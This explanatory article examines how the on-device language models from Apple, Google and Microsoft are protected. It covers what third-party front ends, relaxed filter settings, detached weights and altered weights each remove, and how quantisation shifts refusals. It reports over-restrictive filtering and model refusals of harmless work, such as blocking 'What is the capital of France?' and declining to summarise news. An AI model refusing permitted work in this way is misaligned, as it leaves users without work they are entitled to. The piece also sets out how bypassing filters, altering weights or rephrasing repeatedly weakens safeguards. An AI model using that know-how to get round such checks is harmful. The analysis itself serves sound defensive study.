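# Safety of built-in language models when other software bypasses the vendor's interface

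## How language models are built into operating systems and browsers

A built-in language model is one that the maker of an operating system or web browser installs and runs on the user's device. Apple, Google and Microsoft each ship at least one. These models summarise notifications, proofread messages and transcribe dictation. The vendors also let other companies' apps and websites use them to generate text without renting a server or sending the user's words over a network.

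Vendors put protections in both the model and the ordinary software around it. They train the model to decline some requests and to answer others with care. The surrounding software filters text going in and coming out, adds fixed instructions, and checks which programs may call the model at all. Where a protection is located hardly matters while every request passes through that software. But when another program reaches the model by a route the vendor did not design, part of the protection may be missing. Which part depends on where the program joins the path that a normal request takes.

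### Weights, adapters and the software around them

A language model on a disk is mostly a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model responds to a given text. Weights are also called parameters, so a "3-billion-parameter model" has 3 billion weights. To run the model, a program splits the input into tokens (words or pieces of words), uses the weights to calculate the next token, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

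A phone has little memory to spare for a language model. At the common precision of 16 bits per weight, 3 billion weights take up 6 GB. Quantisation shrinks the file by storing each weight with fewer bits. Apple (2025) compressed its on-device model of about 3 billion parameters to 2 bits per weight, which would reduce 6 GB to roughly 0.75 GB (a little more in practice, because the table that turns tokens into numbers kept 4 bits per weight). Two bits can represent only four values, and rounding weights this coarsely after training does a lot of damage, so Apple simulated the rounding during training to let the weights adjust to it. Apple then trained a small set of extra weights to recover lost quality. The remaining loss was modest. Scores fell by about 4.6% on MGSM, a test of school mathematics in several languages, and rose by 1.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

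Those extra weights are an adapter, a small set of weights that specialises a model for one task. The usual kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It keeps an original weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction, so that the model computes with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. Apple's 2025 toolkit for developers used rank 32, so B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows. If W were 2,048 by 2,048, it would hold about 4.2 million numbers and the adapter about 131,000. Each correction is specific to one W, so each new version of the base model needs new adapters.

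A content filter is a separate classifier or rule list that checks what enters or leaves the model. Apple calls its filters guardrails. The wrapper is all the vendor software between a caller and the weights, including the filters, fixed instructions and access controls. Adapters don't quite fit this division between wrapper and weights, because they are weights themselves, but vendor software normally chooses which one to load for each feature.

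### One request from app to answer

In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) traced requests to Apple's model on a Mac in October 2026, using only the system log, the names and sizes of the files the Mac read, and its memory and power counters. Simon did not open any model files or take any software apart.

An app calls Apple's *Foundation Models framework*, the programming interface for Apple's models, and never accesses the weights itself. The framework passes the request to a background system service, which opens sessions with two further processes that run under a system account rather than the user's.

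One of these processes holds two filter models of 300 million parameters each, a safety classifier and a guard for images, which have their own tokenizer. Judging by their names, they screen the request. The other process holds the main model. It loads the adapter for the task, and the model writes the summary token by token while a much smaller draft model predicts a few tokens ahead to save time. The answer is then checked. The log lists a text sanitiser, a list of forbidden output tokens and a safety configuration for output, but it is not clear from the log which process runs them. Text that passes goes back to the app, which displays it.

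Names in a log are good evidence that a part exists but weaker evidence of what it does. The vendors' documentation, however, is consistent with what the names suggest. Apple confirms that it uses separate guardrail models specific to each language. *Gemini Nano*, Google's guide for developers, describes a request path on Android with nearly the same order: the programming interface, a safety check on the input, the settings for the feature, the runtime with the weights and LoRA adapters, and a safety check on the output. All of this happens inside AICore, the Android system service that runs Google's model. On Windows, the moderation system also evaluates both the prompt and the generated text, according to Microsoft's *Phi Silica platform card*.

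So the three companies use much the same design, with the filter outside the model. In Simon's memory readings, Apple's main model and its safety models together held 2.0 GiB two seconds after a long request, and the safety process accounted for 0.7 GiB of that, about a third. Keeping the filters separate lets Apple update them without retraining or replacing the main model, but it also means the model can produce text without them.

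In a browser, the request comes from a web page, and the browser does the job that the system service does on a Mac or a phone. The model may not yet be on the device. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), when a page first makes a call that needs the model, Chrome runs a quick test of the graphics chip. It then downloads a larger or smaller variant to suit the machine, or none if the machine is too weak. If a feature needs an adapter, Chrome downloads that too. Microsoft's Edge browser works similarly. According to Microsoft's *Prompt API* documentation, Edge downloads the model the first time any site calls it, and all sites then share that copy.

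### What ships now

Apple's 2025 model had about 3 billion parameters. Apple said it was good for summarising, extracting names and facts, refining text and short dialogue, but was not intended as a chatbot for general world knowledge. In June 2026 Apple announced a third generation, built in collaboration with Google, which includes two on-device models. AFM 3 Core again has 3 billion parameters, and AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, of which between 1 and 4 billion are active at a time.

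A 20-billion-parameter model such as Core Advanced would normally crowd everything else out of a phone's working memory, even after quantisation, so Apple keeps most of it in flash storage. Many large models divide their weights into "experts" and use only a few for each token, but flash is too slow for swapping weights at every token. Core Advanced therefore selects a set of experts for the whole prompt, combines them with others that always stay active, and changes the selection only occasionally while it generates text. Simon found the expert weights in a single 4.95 GB file, or about 2 bits per parameter. On the same Mac, a conventionally built open model of the same class occupied about 15 GiB of memory, compared with 2.0 GiB for Apple's model and filters together.

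The larger model needs at least 12 GB of memory, which excludes the standard iPhone 17, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Most Powerful On-Device AI Now Requires iPhone 17 Pro* (2026). Christoffel's *Apple Intelligence now requires almost double the iPhone storage on latest models* (2026) reports that the storage needed for Apple's AI features rose from 8 GB to as much as 14 GB on the newer iPhones when iOS 27 came out in September. That figure covers all the features together, not a single model.

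Google's built-in model is Gemini Nano, which runs on Android through AICore and on computers through Chrome. In Chrome it comes in different sizes, and Google gives 2 and 4 billion parameters as examples. Chrome also uses the model in its own scam detector.

Microsoft is partway through replacing its built-in language models. Windows has used Phi Silica, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on Copilot+ PCs, which have a neural processing unit (a chip for AI workloads). Microsoft has since offered Phi Silica in preview on graphics chips as well. Edge had a different model, Phi-4-mini, with about 4 billion parameters. Many machines could not meet its hardware requirements, and in June 2026 Microsoft added a smaller successor, Aion-1.0-Instruct, to Edge's test versions (Microsoft, 2026). The new model can run on weaker graphics chips and even on computers without one.

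The successor, Aion Instruct, is now out of preview. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*, reported that on 19 November Microsoft replaced Phi-4-mini with it as Edge's built-in model and publicly released the weights under the permissive MIT licence. Local Model Watch's *「Aion-1.0-Instruct-2.3B」2.3Bのテキスト生成モデル* (2026), a Japanese article of the same date, also covers the public release. According to the schedule in Al-Joundi (2026), *Microsoft Aion Instruct*, the model will reach Windows testers in late November and ordinary Windows users in late January 2027. It is smaller than Phi Silica but can take in 32,000 tokens of text at once, compared with 3,500. Microsoft also plans to build a larger model from the same family, with 14 billion parameters, into Windows for tasks that require a series of actions, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Microsoft Announces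 Aion 1.0, The On-Device SLM Family Built Into Windows*.

| Vendor and model | Parameters | Where it runs | Main intended uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | Version 27 systems on iPhone 15 Pro, iPhone 16 and later, and iPads and Macs with M1 or later; up to 8 GB of storage for all AI features | Summarising, extracting, refining and classifying text |
| Apple, AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, 1–4 billion active | Newer devices with at least 12 GB of memory; up to 14 GB of storage for all AI features | Siri's voices, dictation, requests from apps |
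| Google, Gemini Nano on Android | No figure in Google's guide | Android devices with AICore | Summaries, proofreading, rewriting, image descriptions, speech |
| Google, Gemini Nano in Chrome | Variants such as 2 and 4 billion | Computers that pass Chrome's hardware check | Summaries, proofreading, scam detection |
| Microsoft, Phi Silica in Windows | 3.8 billion | Copilot+ PCs; graphics chips in preview | Summaries, rewriting, tables, short texts |
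| Microsoft, Aion Instruct in Edge | 2.3 billion | Many PCs, including some without a graphics chip; Windows itself from January 2027 | Text generation, summaries, structured output |

These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and their vendors warn of their limits. According to Simon, Apple advises developers against using its on-device model for basic mathematics, code or logical reasoning. Core Advanced came last of the four models that Simon ran on a set of 20 mathematics problems. According to Faisal, Microsoft warns that Aion Instruct can miss details and get facts wrong, and that it is not a source of world knowledge. These limits matter when assessing the danger of a bypass, because a built-in model is on a great many devices but is much weaker than the strongest model a determined person could run or rent.

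### The same model in a data centre and on a desk

With a cloud model, the user's device sends text to the vendor's computers and gets text back. The weights and filters stay under the vendor's control. The vendor can log requests, look for patterns of abuse and suspend the accounts responsible. If someone finds a gap in the safeguards, the vendor can close it for every user that day without anyone installing an update. The vendor can also limit use. Apple sets daily limits on the features that depend on its server models, and it can enforce them because every request has to go through a server.

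Not every vendor uses all of these powers. Apple runs its server models on Private Cloud Compute and promises that the system doesn't store user data or share it with anyone, including Apple. Under that promise, Apple can't see requests or follow the usual practice of checking logs for misuse. It still controls the model because it holds the server weights and decides what software runs in front of them.

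Vendors have less control over a language model on a device than over one in the cloud, and less ability to monitor its use. The weights and filters sit on hardware that someone else owns, and the model can answer with the network switched off. Google's AICore keeps no record of inputs or outputs and has no direct connection to the internet. This privacy is the main attraction for users, but it means Google cannot watch for abuse in the way a cloud provider can, because it has promised not to collect the data it would need.

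Some apps use Gemini Nano when they can and a cloud model when they cannot. Google recommends that developers of these apps keep sensitive system prompts (the fixed instructions that a developer gives a model) on the server. If the instructions are stored in the app, the device's owner may be able to read them. Google also offers a service that protects the cloud model by checking that requests come from a genuine app.

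The vendor keeps some control over the model after it is installed. Android isolates AICore from most other software, and Google can change the short list of exceptions only through a full system update. Microsoft distributes new versions of Phi Silica as Windows components, such as *KB5124880* for machines with Intel chips. Chrome exercises the most control of the three. It checks for a new model whenever the browser starts and for new adapters every day, and it swaps in the new model without interrupting users. It can also delete the model, even mid-session, for instance when disk space runs low or an employer's policy turns the feature off.

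Updating a built-in model takes time and requires the device to be online. Chrome downloads each new model in full, because the weights can differ so much between versions that sending only the changes would be slow. It keeps using the old model until the download finishes. A laptop that stays offline for a month misses any updates to the model and its safeguards released in that time.

App developers can now switch between on-device and server models without much effort. Apple's framework lets apps use its on-device model, its server models and outside models such as Claude and Gemini through a single programming interface, although Simon notes that the app itself has to choose the server model. Google's equivalent can switch to the cloud automatically when Gemini Nano is unavailable. Two people using the same feature of the same app may therefore have quite different protections, one from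 filters on a vendor's server and the other from filters on their own phone.

Updates and deletions also affect only the copy managed by the vendor's software, such as Chrome or Windows, and not copies of the weights stored elsewhere. For most built-in models, such a copy exists only if someone has taken the weights from where the vendor put them. That step is unnecessary for Aion Instruct because Microsoft has published the model's weights.

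## What counts as a bypass, and what each kind leaves in place

A safety guarantee is a claim about a model's outputs that holds only for a stated route to the model, a stated user and an unmodified system. For example, a vendor might promise that nobody using an ordinary app can get a bomb recipe from the built-in model through the vendor interface on an unaltered copy of macOS 27.0. The promise doesn't cover other routes, so taking one doesn't break it. People easily miss this when they read that a model "is safe", or that a new tool has "unlocked" it.

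### Guarantees and tendencies

The route a program takes to the model matters because the filters are applied there. As far as researchers at RSAC, the organisation behind the RSA security conference, could determine, users and apps cannot access the readable weights of Apple's model and have to go through the Foundation Models framework, which lets the operating system control how they communicate with the model. If that is right, programs that look very different share one route, and a promise about that route covers all of them.

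The user matters because some protections depend on who wrote which text. In Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for app developers, an Apple safety engineer explained that Apple trains the model to obey instructions over prompts. The developer writes the instructions, while prompts may come from anyone using the app. Developers should therefore never put a user's text into the instructions. This separation protects a developer from the app's users, but it does nothing when the same person writes both the instructions and the prompt, as people normally do with a command-line tool.

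A description of an "unmodified system" has to include the version. Apple's documentation page for *SystemLanguageModel* lists three versions of the on-device model so far: one for systems 26.0 to 26.3, one for 26.4 and one for 27.0. On macOS 27, the version number isn't enough to identify the model. According to the website of apfel, a third-party tool for using Apple's model, only Macs with an M3 or newer chip and enough memory get the larger Core Advanced model, so the same request sent through the same app can reach different models on different Macs.

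Most of the evidence about these protections is a success rate measured on one set of requests and one version of the software, which is weaker than a guarantee. A filter that stopped 95% of a test set will do about as well on new requests only if they resemble the test set, and a person who wants a harmful answer has every reason to look for requests that don't. A guarantee would have to cover requests that nobody has thought of yet, and nobody knows how to give one for what a language model or a classifier will do with arbitrary text. Engineers can give guarantees for parts of the ordinary software in between. For example, they can build and check a system in which every request through a given interface passes through the filter, but they can only estimate how often the filter will classify those requests correctly.

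In Apple's 2025 talk, the safety engineer first made the protections sound like a guarantee. The engineer told developers that with Apple's guardrails "you don't have to worry about the worst", and that the output filter makes sure harmful answers are blocked even when someone has crafted a prompt to get past the input filter. Later, the engineer compared the protections to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it, which is a much better description of a set of tendencies.

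Developers' complaints show how much the filters' behaviour varies. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one developer found that an early test version blocked the question "What is the capital of France?" and the same question about other real countries, but answered it for Gondor and Westeros. The next test version answered for both real and fictional countries. In a later post, a developer reported that Apple's server model on iOS 27 often raised filter errors over harmless song analysis and gave different results for identical requests.

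Another developer asked, in *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, why requests that used to work had begun to trigger the filters around the time of the 26.5 releases. Apple's list of model versions shows no new model at 26.5, so if the developer was right, the filters probably changed while the model stayed the same. One report isn't enough to confirm this, but it illustrates why a test result from the spring may not describe the same Mac in the summer.

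### Four cases

Software can get around a vendor's own apps in four ways that matter for safety, and each removes different things.

With an alternative front end, third-party software sends requests through the vendor's public programming interface, so they still pass through the vendor's filters and reach the same weights. The requests lose whatever protection the vendor's app would have added. For example, the vendor's app may offer only a proofreading button, while the alternative offers a chat box that accepts any request. Apple told developers in 2025 to think of safety as four layers: the built-in filters, safety instructions, the app's control over what users may enter, and measures for the particular use, such as an allergy warning on recipes. An alternative front end keeps the built-in filters, but its developer is responsible for the other three layers, and a general-purpose tool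 may have very little in them.

A relaxed filter setting is one that the vendor itself documents and offers, as Apple does for apps that transform existing text. It leaves the model's own training in place. In *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, the developer of a news app reports that the relaxed setting stopped the filter errors, but the model often wrote a sentence explaining why it couldn't summarise the article. This happened most with political stories and some rumours about Apple.

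The thread shows the two protections separately. A filter raises an error, which an app can catch. A refusal by the model usually arrives as ordinary text, and Apple's engineer conceded that an app can't always tell it apart from an answer. The engineer also warned against believing the model's reasons for refusing, since it generates them the same way as all its other text.

Detached weights run outside the vendor's software, so they lose the vendor's fixed instructions, permission checks and updates. They also have no filter unless the person running them adds one. The effects of training remain in the weights, so a detached model may well still decline some requests. But the vendor tested the model with particular instructions and settings, so the refusal rate in those tests may not hold without them.

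Unlike the other three cases, altering the weights changes the model itself rather than how other software reaches it. Training the model further, attaching an adapter or editing the weights directly can each weaken its refusals. The altered model might then run outside the vendor's software, or inside it with the filters still on.

Apple used to support one form of altered weights. Its adapter training toolkit gave developers sample code and model assets that matched a particular system version, and their apps could load the resulting adapter through the framework. An adapter trained to write in a company's house style counts as altered weights here, although it is not an attack. When a developer asked in *Adapter Training Toolkit* about a release for the new systems, the reply was that Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27. The toolkit's final release does not work with version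 27, according to a notice quoted in *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*.

The table splits altered weights into two rows, because where they run matters as much as the alteration does.

| Case | Refusal training | Vendor's filters | Vendor's fixed instructions | Access control | Vendor's updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative front end | Remains | Remain | Those in the vendor's apps are gone; the front end may add its own | Remains | Continue |
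| Relaxed filter setting | Remains | Remain in part | Depends on the app | Remains | Continue |
| Detached weights | Remains, though its strength may differ | Gone | Gone | Gone | Stop |
| Altered weights inside the vendor's software | May be weaker | Remain | Depends on the app | Remains | Continue, but a new model may not accept the old alteration |
| Altered weights, detached | May be weaker | Gone | Gone | Gone | Stop |

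The word "bypass" suggests that the vendor objects, but the table doesn't record vendor approval, which is separate from whether protections remain. A vendor may object to a tool that leaves every filter running or give away weights that run with no filter, and both have happened this year.

### Tools that "unlock" Apple's model

Developers began building alternative front ends almost as soon as Apple opened its framework. In June 2025 a group called gety-ai released one on GitHub, described in its *Apple On-Device OpenAI API* (2025). The app calls Apple's public framework and runs a small server on the user's Mac that accepts requests in the format OpenAI uses for its cloud models. Many programs can already send requests in that format, so they can use Apple's model with almost no changes.

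gety-ai gave the tool a window because an Apple engineer had said that Apple limits how often a command-line tool without a window may call the model, but not how often an app in the foreground may. gety-ai still warned users that they might hit the limit. This design and warning suggest that the tool still runs through Apple's software, because a program that had escaped that software would not need to be designed around Apple's rate limits.

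The better-known tool is apfel, which Franz Enzenhofer published in March 2026. It offers a command-line tool, a local server in OpenAI's format and a simple chat. In April its website said, "Apple locked it behind Siri. apfel sets it free". But a diagram further down the same page showed each request going through Apple's framework to Apple's model. Some coverage repeated the idea that the model had been locked. The headline of AInauten's *Your Mac Already Has a Free AI Model Built in* says readers will learn how to "unlock" the model, though the article correctly says that the tool exposes a model Apple already ships through its framework. By November apfel's website no longer included the line about setting the model free.

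apfel did make the model more convenient to use. Anyone who could write an app in Swift, Apple's programming language, had been able to send the model text since macOS 26 came out, but people who wanted to use it from a script or a program in another language could not. *Testing Apple's On-Device LLM* (cbuctok, 2026), which covers a week of using apfel on fifteen tasks, likewise describes it as a wrapper around Apple's framework. In those tests, the tool was fast and accurate at sorting text into categories but very slow at anything complex, and it made no network calls.

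The filters also still apply in apfel. The project's documentation lists them as a limitation and warns that they may block harmless prompts. The tool can also request Apple's relaxed setting, which moves it from the first row of the table to the second. When apfel runs as a server, whoever starts it chooses the setting for every request, and someone using another program that connects to the server may not know which setting applies. Any promise about "the user" therefore has a gap, even though every component behaves as Apple documents.

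Front ends can widen what the model is used for. apfel can connect the model to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, and one of its demonstrations turns plain English into a command for the computer and runs it once the user confirms. A separate project built on apfel lets the model read files, calendars and mail. Apple's filters check text that comes back from tools as well as text that the user types, but they screen for harmful content. A command that deletes the wrong folder contains nothing offensive, so there is little reason to expect a filter to stop it.

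Apple then announced its own command-line front end, fm, on 8 June 2026 and released it with macOS 27 on 14 September. In Apple's *Build AI-powered scripts with the fm CLI and Python SDK*, an engineer on the framework team explains that the models had previously been available only from Swift code, and introduces fm and the Python SDK. The engineer demonstrates a script that uses the model to separate drafts from final versions in a messy folder and then moves the files accordingly. People had been using apfel for this sort of task since the spring.

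Apple's tool also includes a local server. *Apple's Foundation Models Dynamic Profiles and the fm CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes it as a server for chat completions, which is again the OpenAI format. So Apple now provides commands, a chat and a server, as apfel does. However, the licence restricts programmatic use, and one developer asked Apple, in *Is programmatic use of fm serve from a distributed macOS app permitted?*, whether an app sold to the public may rely on the server.

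Enzenhofer's project compared apfel with Apple's server in October on a Mac with an M2 chip. Both tools ran the same model through the same framework and counted the same number of tokens. A short prompt took 0.35 seconds with apfel and 0.30 seconds with Apple's server. When the filters blocked a request, Apple's server returned a generic server error. The project lists this as a flaw in Apple's server. It may be one, but the error is also evidence that Apple's filters run behind its own server just as they run behind apfel.

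Between March and September, using the built-in model from a command line went from an unofficial trick to an advertised feature of macOS. The protections a request passed through stayed much the same. Anyone who called apfel a bypass in April because Apple hadn't sanctioned that kind of use would have had to stop calling it one in September, even though the danger hadn't changed.

Chrome also has alternative front ends. A Gizmodo reporter found a third-party web page that adds a chat window to Chrome's built-in Gemini Nano. Chrome's strict default settings blocked it at first, and the reporter had to grant a series of alarming-sounding permissions before the model would run. The page replaced the interface, but Chrome still controlled whether the model could be used.

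### Weights outside the vendor's software

Detached use is possible with Aion Instruct, Edge's built-in model, because Microsoft has published the weights and anyone may run the model without Edge. A person who downloads the weights doesn't get the protection of Edge's wrapper and starts with only whatever caution Microsoft trained into the model.

This case is hypothetical for Apple's current models. RSAC researchers who set out to attack the system found no direct way for users or apps to reach the readable weights. Apple's old toolkit gave developers model assets to train against, so some version of the earlier model has been used outside the framework with Apple's permission. That arrangement ended with the version 26 systems.

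Gemini Nano is harder to classify. In May 2026 some Chrome users discovered a large file that the browser had downloaded without much explanation, and a rumour spread that it was spyware. Android Authority identified the file as Gemini Nano, and Google told the publication that it had offered the model in Chrome since 2024. The file is a copy of the weights, but its presence on someone's disk isn't evidence that anybody has run the current version without Chrome, so detached use of Gemini Nano is also best treated as hypothetical.

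### The arithmetic of stacked layers

In Apple's Swiss cheese analogy, a harmful answer gets out only where the holes in all the slices line up. The rates below are invented to illustrate what happens when a slice is missing.

For this purpose it is simplest to count three layers: an input filter, the model's own refusals, and an output filter. Suppose 1,000 harmful requests arrive. The input filter stops 90% of them, which leaves 100. The model refuses 80% of those, which leaves 20. The output filter stops 90% of the answers to those, and 2 get through. In general, if the layers stop shares *a*, *r* and *b* of what reaches them, the number that gets through is

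1,000 × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *b*).

The formula is always correct if *b* is the share of answers reaching the output filter that the filter stops. It is a mistake to test the filter by itself, find that it stops 90% of harmful text, and use that figure for *b*, because the harmful text that reaches the filter in practice has already got past two other layers. The same company built all three layers, perhaps with similar examples in mind, so each may fail to detect a harmful request in an unusual dialect or on an obscure subject. If the output filter stops only half of the harmful answers that reach it, 10 get through instead of 2.

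| Situation | Input filter stops | Model refuses | Output filter stops | Get through, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, misses unrelated | 90% | 80% | 90% | 2 |
| All layers, misses overlap | 90% | 80% | 50% | 10 |
| Altered weights, filters still on, misses unrelated | 90% | 10% | 90% | 9 |
| Altered weights, filters still on, misses overlap | 90% | 10% | 50% | 45 |
| Detached weights | No filter | 80% | No filter | 200 |
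| Altered weights, detached | No filter | 10% | No filter | 900 |

An alternative front end stays in the first two rows, though perhaps with slightly worse results because it lacks the app's own precautions. A relaxed setting falls between those rows and detached use, depending on how much filtering it leaves. Detaching the weights raises the number of harmful requests that get through from 2 or 10 to 200. If someone has also altered the weights so that the model refuses only 10% of harmful requests, 900 get through. The same alteration lets through only 9 or 45 with the filters on, so it does far more damage without them.

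The figure of 200 probably overstates the effect of detaching, because it assumes that the model would refuse 80% of all 1,000 requests. That rate comes from the 100 requests that the input filter missed in the full stack, which were presumably the subtle ones. A detached model also receives the 900 that the filter would have caught, and many of them will be blatant. If the model refuses 95% of those 900 and 80% of the other 100, then 65 requests get through (45 plus 20).

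When the model and the filters tend to catch and miss the same requests, the complete system lets through more harmful answers than multiplying their miss rates suggests. Losing the filters also does less harm, because the model still refuses many of the requests they would have blocked. Detaching the weights from the filters multiplies harmful answers by 100 if the layers' misses are unrelated, but by 6.5, from 10 to 65, if the layers overlap in this way. Anyone arguing about how bad a bypass would be should say which case they are assuming.

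The middle number matters most for detached weights, but it is difficult to measure from the outside because the filters get in the way. The security firm CyCraft tested Apple's model through the framework in 2025. Its *A First Look* reports that the filters typically intercepted openly malicious prompts, which made the model's own caution hard to demonstrate separately. The firm could see that caution only on questions that were sensitive but not threatening. A good result for the whole stack is therefore weak evidence of how the weights would behave alone.

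The numbers also cover only requests sent once each, while a determined person can rephrase and try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, it would take about 350 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one harmful answer. At 1% it would take about 70, and at 20% three or four. Real attempts aren't independent, since a request that fails for a good reason will tend to keep failing, and a rate limit would slow them down. But if a built-in model sends no data back to its vendor, the vendor can't notice repeated attempts and step in, as a cloud provider could.

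## Protections trained into the weights

When someone runs a built-in model outside the vendor's software, the vendor's filters no longer apply, and the only protections left are those trained into the weights. Vendors can build these in by keeping dangerous material out of the training text, showing the model examples of good refusals, rewarding it for careful answers, and adding safety examples when they train adapters. These protections vary a lot in how well they last, and the safety examples used to train an adapter protect only the features that load it.

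### How a model learns to refuse

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. To keep the model from learning about nerve agents, for example, a developer can first run a classifier over the collection and remove the documents it flags. This is called data filtering. It keeps knowledge out of the model but doesn't teach it to refuse requests, because a model that has only been pre-trained has no habit of refusing and continues whatever text it gets.

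The habit comes from post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, people or a stronger model write a good response *y* to each request *x*, and training adjusts the weights θ to lower

−log *p*(*y* | *x*; θ),

which is small when the model considers the written response likely. If *x* is a request for a bomb recipe and *y* is a polite refusal, the model becomes more likely to refuse that request and others like it. The formula treats a refusal just like a recipe for soup. The model learns both in the same way and can lose both in the same way.

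Supervised examples work less well for questions with no single right answer, such as what dose of a medicine is safe, where a flat refusal may do as much harm as a careless reply. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for these questions. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which they would prefer. The main model then writes answers, and training shifts its weights towards the kinds of answer that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike needless refusals as well as reckless answers, the main model learns to avoid both.

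Adapters are trained last, and their training data can also include safety examples more specific than general training allows. A summariser, for instance, has to learn not to obey instructions hidden in an email.

### What the vendors have disclosed

Apple has disclosed the most, though chiefly about its oldest model. In *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024), Apple described safety as one of many post-training tasks that it worked on together, not as a separate stage at the end. It put adversarial requests into both the supervised examples and the RLHF data. More than 10% of the training data was adversarial or dealt with safety or sensitive subjects. (The figure appears in Apple's account of post-training, so it presumably leaves out the vastly larger pre-training text.)

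The adapters also had their own safety training. Apple noticed that its on-device model tended to answer questions or follow instructions in a message it was supposed to summarise. The larger server model didn't have this tendency, so Apple used it to write proper summaries of such messages and trained the summarising adapter on them. Apple also trained that adapter not to amplify harmful or sensitive content. Both improvements are in the adapter, so a program that uses the same base weights with a different adapter, or with none, doesn't get them.

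Apple tested the models on more than a thousand adversarial prompts, leaving out easy ones that every version had handled well. Human graders found that the on-device model broke Apple's policy on 7.5% of them, while five open models from other companies broke it on 13.6% to 51.3%. The comparison favours Apple somewhat, because the other models had not been trained to follow Apple's policy. It also isn't clear whether the result applies to the model on people's phones. Apple ran its human evaluations of general ability on the 16-bit model without adapters, while the shipped version averaged 3.7 bits per weight.

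Apple's later announcements give less detail. For its 2025 models, Apple excluded profanity and unsafe material from the training text, trained for safety in several languages, and again added safety data to the adapters for its features. Apple says the third generation went through supervised fine-tuning and several stages of reinforcement learning, and reports "significant progress" in aligning its models with its principles. Neither announcement includes a violation rate, so the 7.5% rate is for a model two generations old.

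Google's fullest public description, also from 2024, is *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano*, in which two of its engineers, Zhang and Couque (2024), listed three protections. Google trains all Gemini models to take safety into account. When it trains an adapter for an app, it includes safety data specific to that app's use, to preserve or even improve the model's behaviour. Filters check the input and output. Google's current developer guide still shows the adapters and both filters. The training is harder to check, because Zhang and Couque gave no refusal rates and qualified the point about adapters with "where applicable".

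Microsoft has disclosed the least about training. Its platform card for Phi Silica describes the filters at length, but the section on safety measures doesn't mention refusal training. The card refers readers to Microsoft's general standards for responsible AI, and Microsoft has released no evaluation figures for the model. The safety reviews mentioned in the card include checks that the filter settings work. Phi Silica may well refuse many requests without the filters, but outsiders can't tell from the card how many.

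### Refusing and not knowing

A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still know how, and anything that weakens the refusal makes that knowledge available again. If the model never learned the method, it can't explain it, no matter who runs it or what software they use. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model therefore looks like much the better protection for detached weights, which raises the question of why vendors don't rely on it more.

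One reason is that built-in models have to work with unpleasant material. In 2024 Apple avoided aggressive filtering of its pre-training text because later features might have to handle such content with care or operate on it directly. A phone that summarises messages will eventually have to summarise one about an overdose, and a model trained on no text about overdoses will do it badly.

Filtering is also limited because it removes documents, and many dangerous abilities don't depend on particular documents. Hacking, for example, draws heavily on general skill at programming and reasoning, which developers have good reason to keep improving. Removing every guide to breaking into computers leaves that skill in place.

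Filtering should work better where the danger lies in specialised facts, and there is good evidence that it does. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The models lacked that knowledge, showed no observed loss in unrelated abilities, and resisted later attempts to teach it to them with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. However, they could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, so a built-in model connected to a search tool or a folder of documents could use what it retrieves from them.

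Small size also limits what built-in models know. A model with 3 billion parameters can't hold much specialist chemistry, and vendors already warn developers not to trust these models on facts. But nobody designed or tested this limit as a safeguard, and it weakens as the models grow, with Apple's newest on-device model now at 20 billion parameters.

Filtering knowledge out of the training data does not prevent harms that need no special knowledge. Any model that can write a polite email from a bank can write a fraudulent one, and no plausible filter would remove the ability to insult people. The weights can protect people from harassment, scams and similar harms only through refusals, so it matters how easily refusals change.

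### What compression does to refusals

Quantisation rounds every weight, and the small rounding errors together slightly shift the probabilities of the next token. Where the model strongly favours one token, the shift makes no difference, which helps explain why scores on ordinary tests hardly change. Refusals are more easily affected because they depend heavily on the first few tokens of a reply. Suppose a model gives 52% to an opening that leads to a refusal and 48% to one that leads to an answer. Moving three percentage points from the first to the second makes the answer more likely, and the rest of the reply changes with the opening. A shift in the other direction can make a refusal more likely.

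*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found that 4-bit quantization can make a chat model more or less cautious. It compared three open chat models with their own 4-bit copies. The models had 3 to 4 billion parameters, about the size of many built-in ones. The 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B fulfilled about 10 percentage points fewer of 400 prompts written to get past a model's refusals. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so its added caution didn't reflect better judgement. Qwen2.5 3B became less cautious only in a second test, designed to make refusing harder, where its rate of harmful answers rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Qwen3 4B showed no significant shift in either test.

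Kaya also made 8-bit copies, which should behave almost exactly like the originals. But in the harder test, the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, sometimes towards compliance and sometimes away from it, with no clear change in the overall rates. A screenshot of a compressed model answering a prompt that the original refused is therefore poor evidence that compression weakened the model's protections.

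To test whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect, Kaya shuffled the rounding errors among the weights or replaced them with random noise of equal size. The average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the estimated effect, and halving them still made Llama comply 5.8 points less often. The shift therefore comes from the exact pattern of rounding, not from the number of bits. Another common 4-bit format, which rounds differently, shifted neither Llama nor Qwen2.5.

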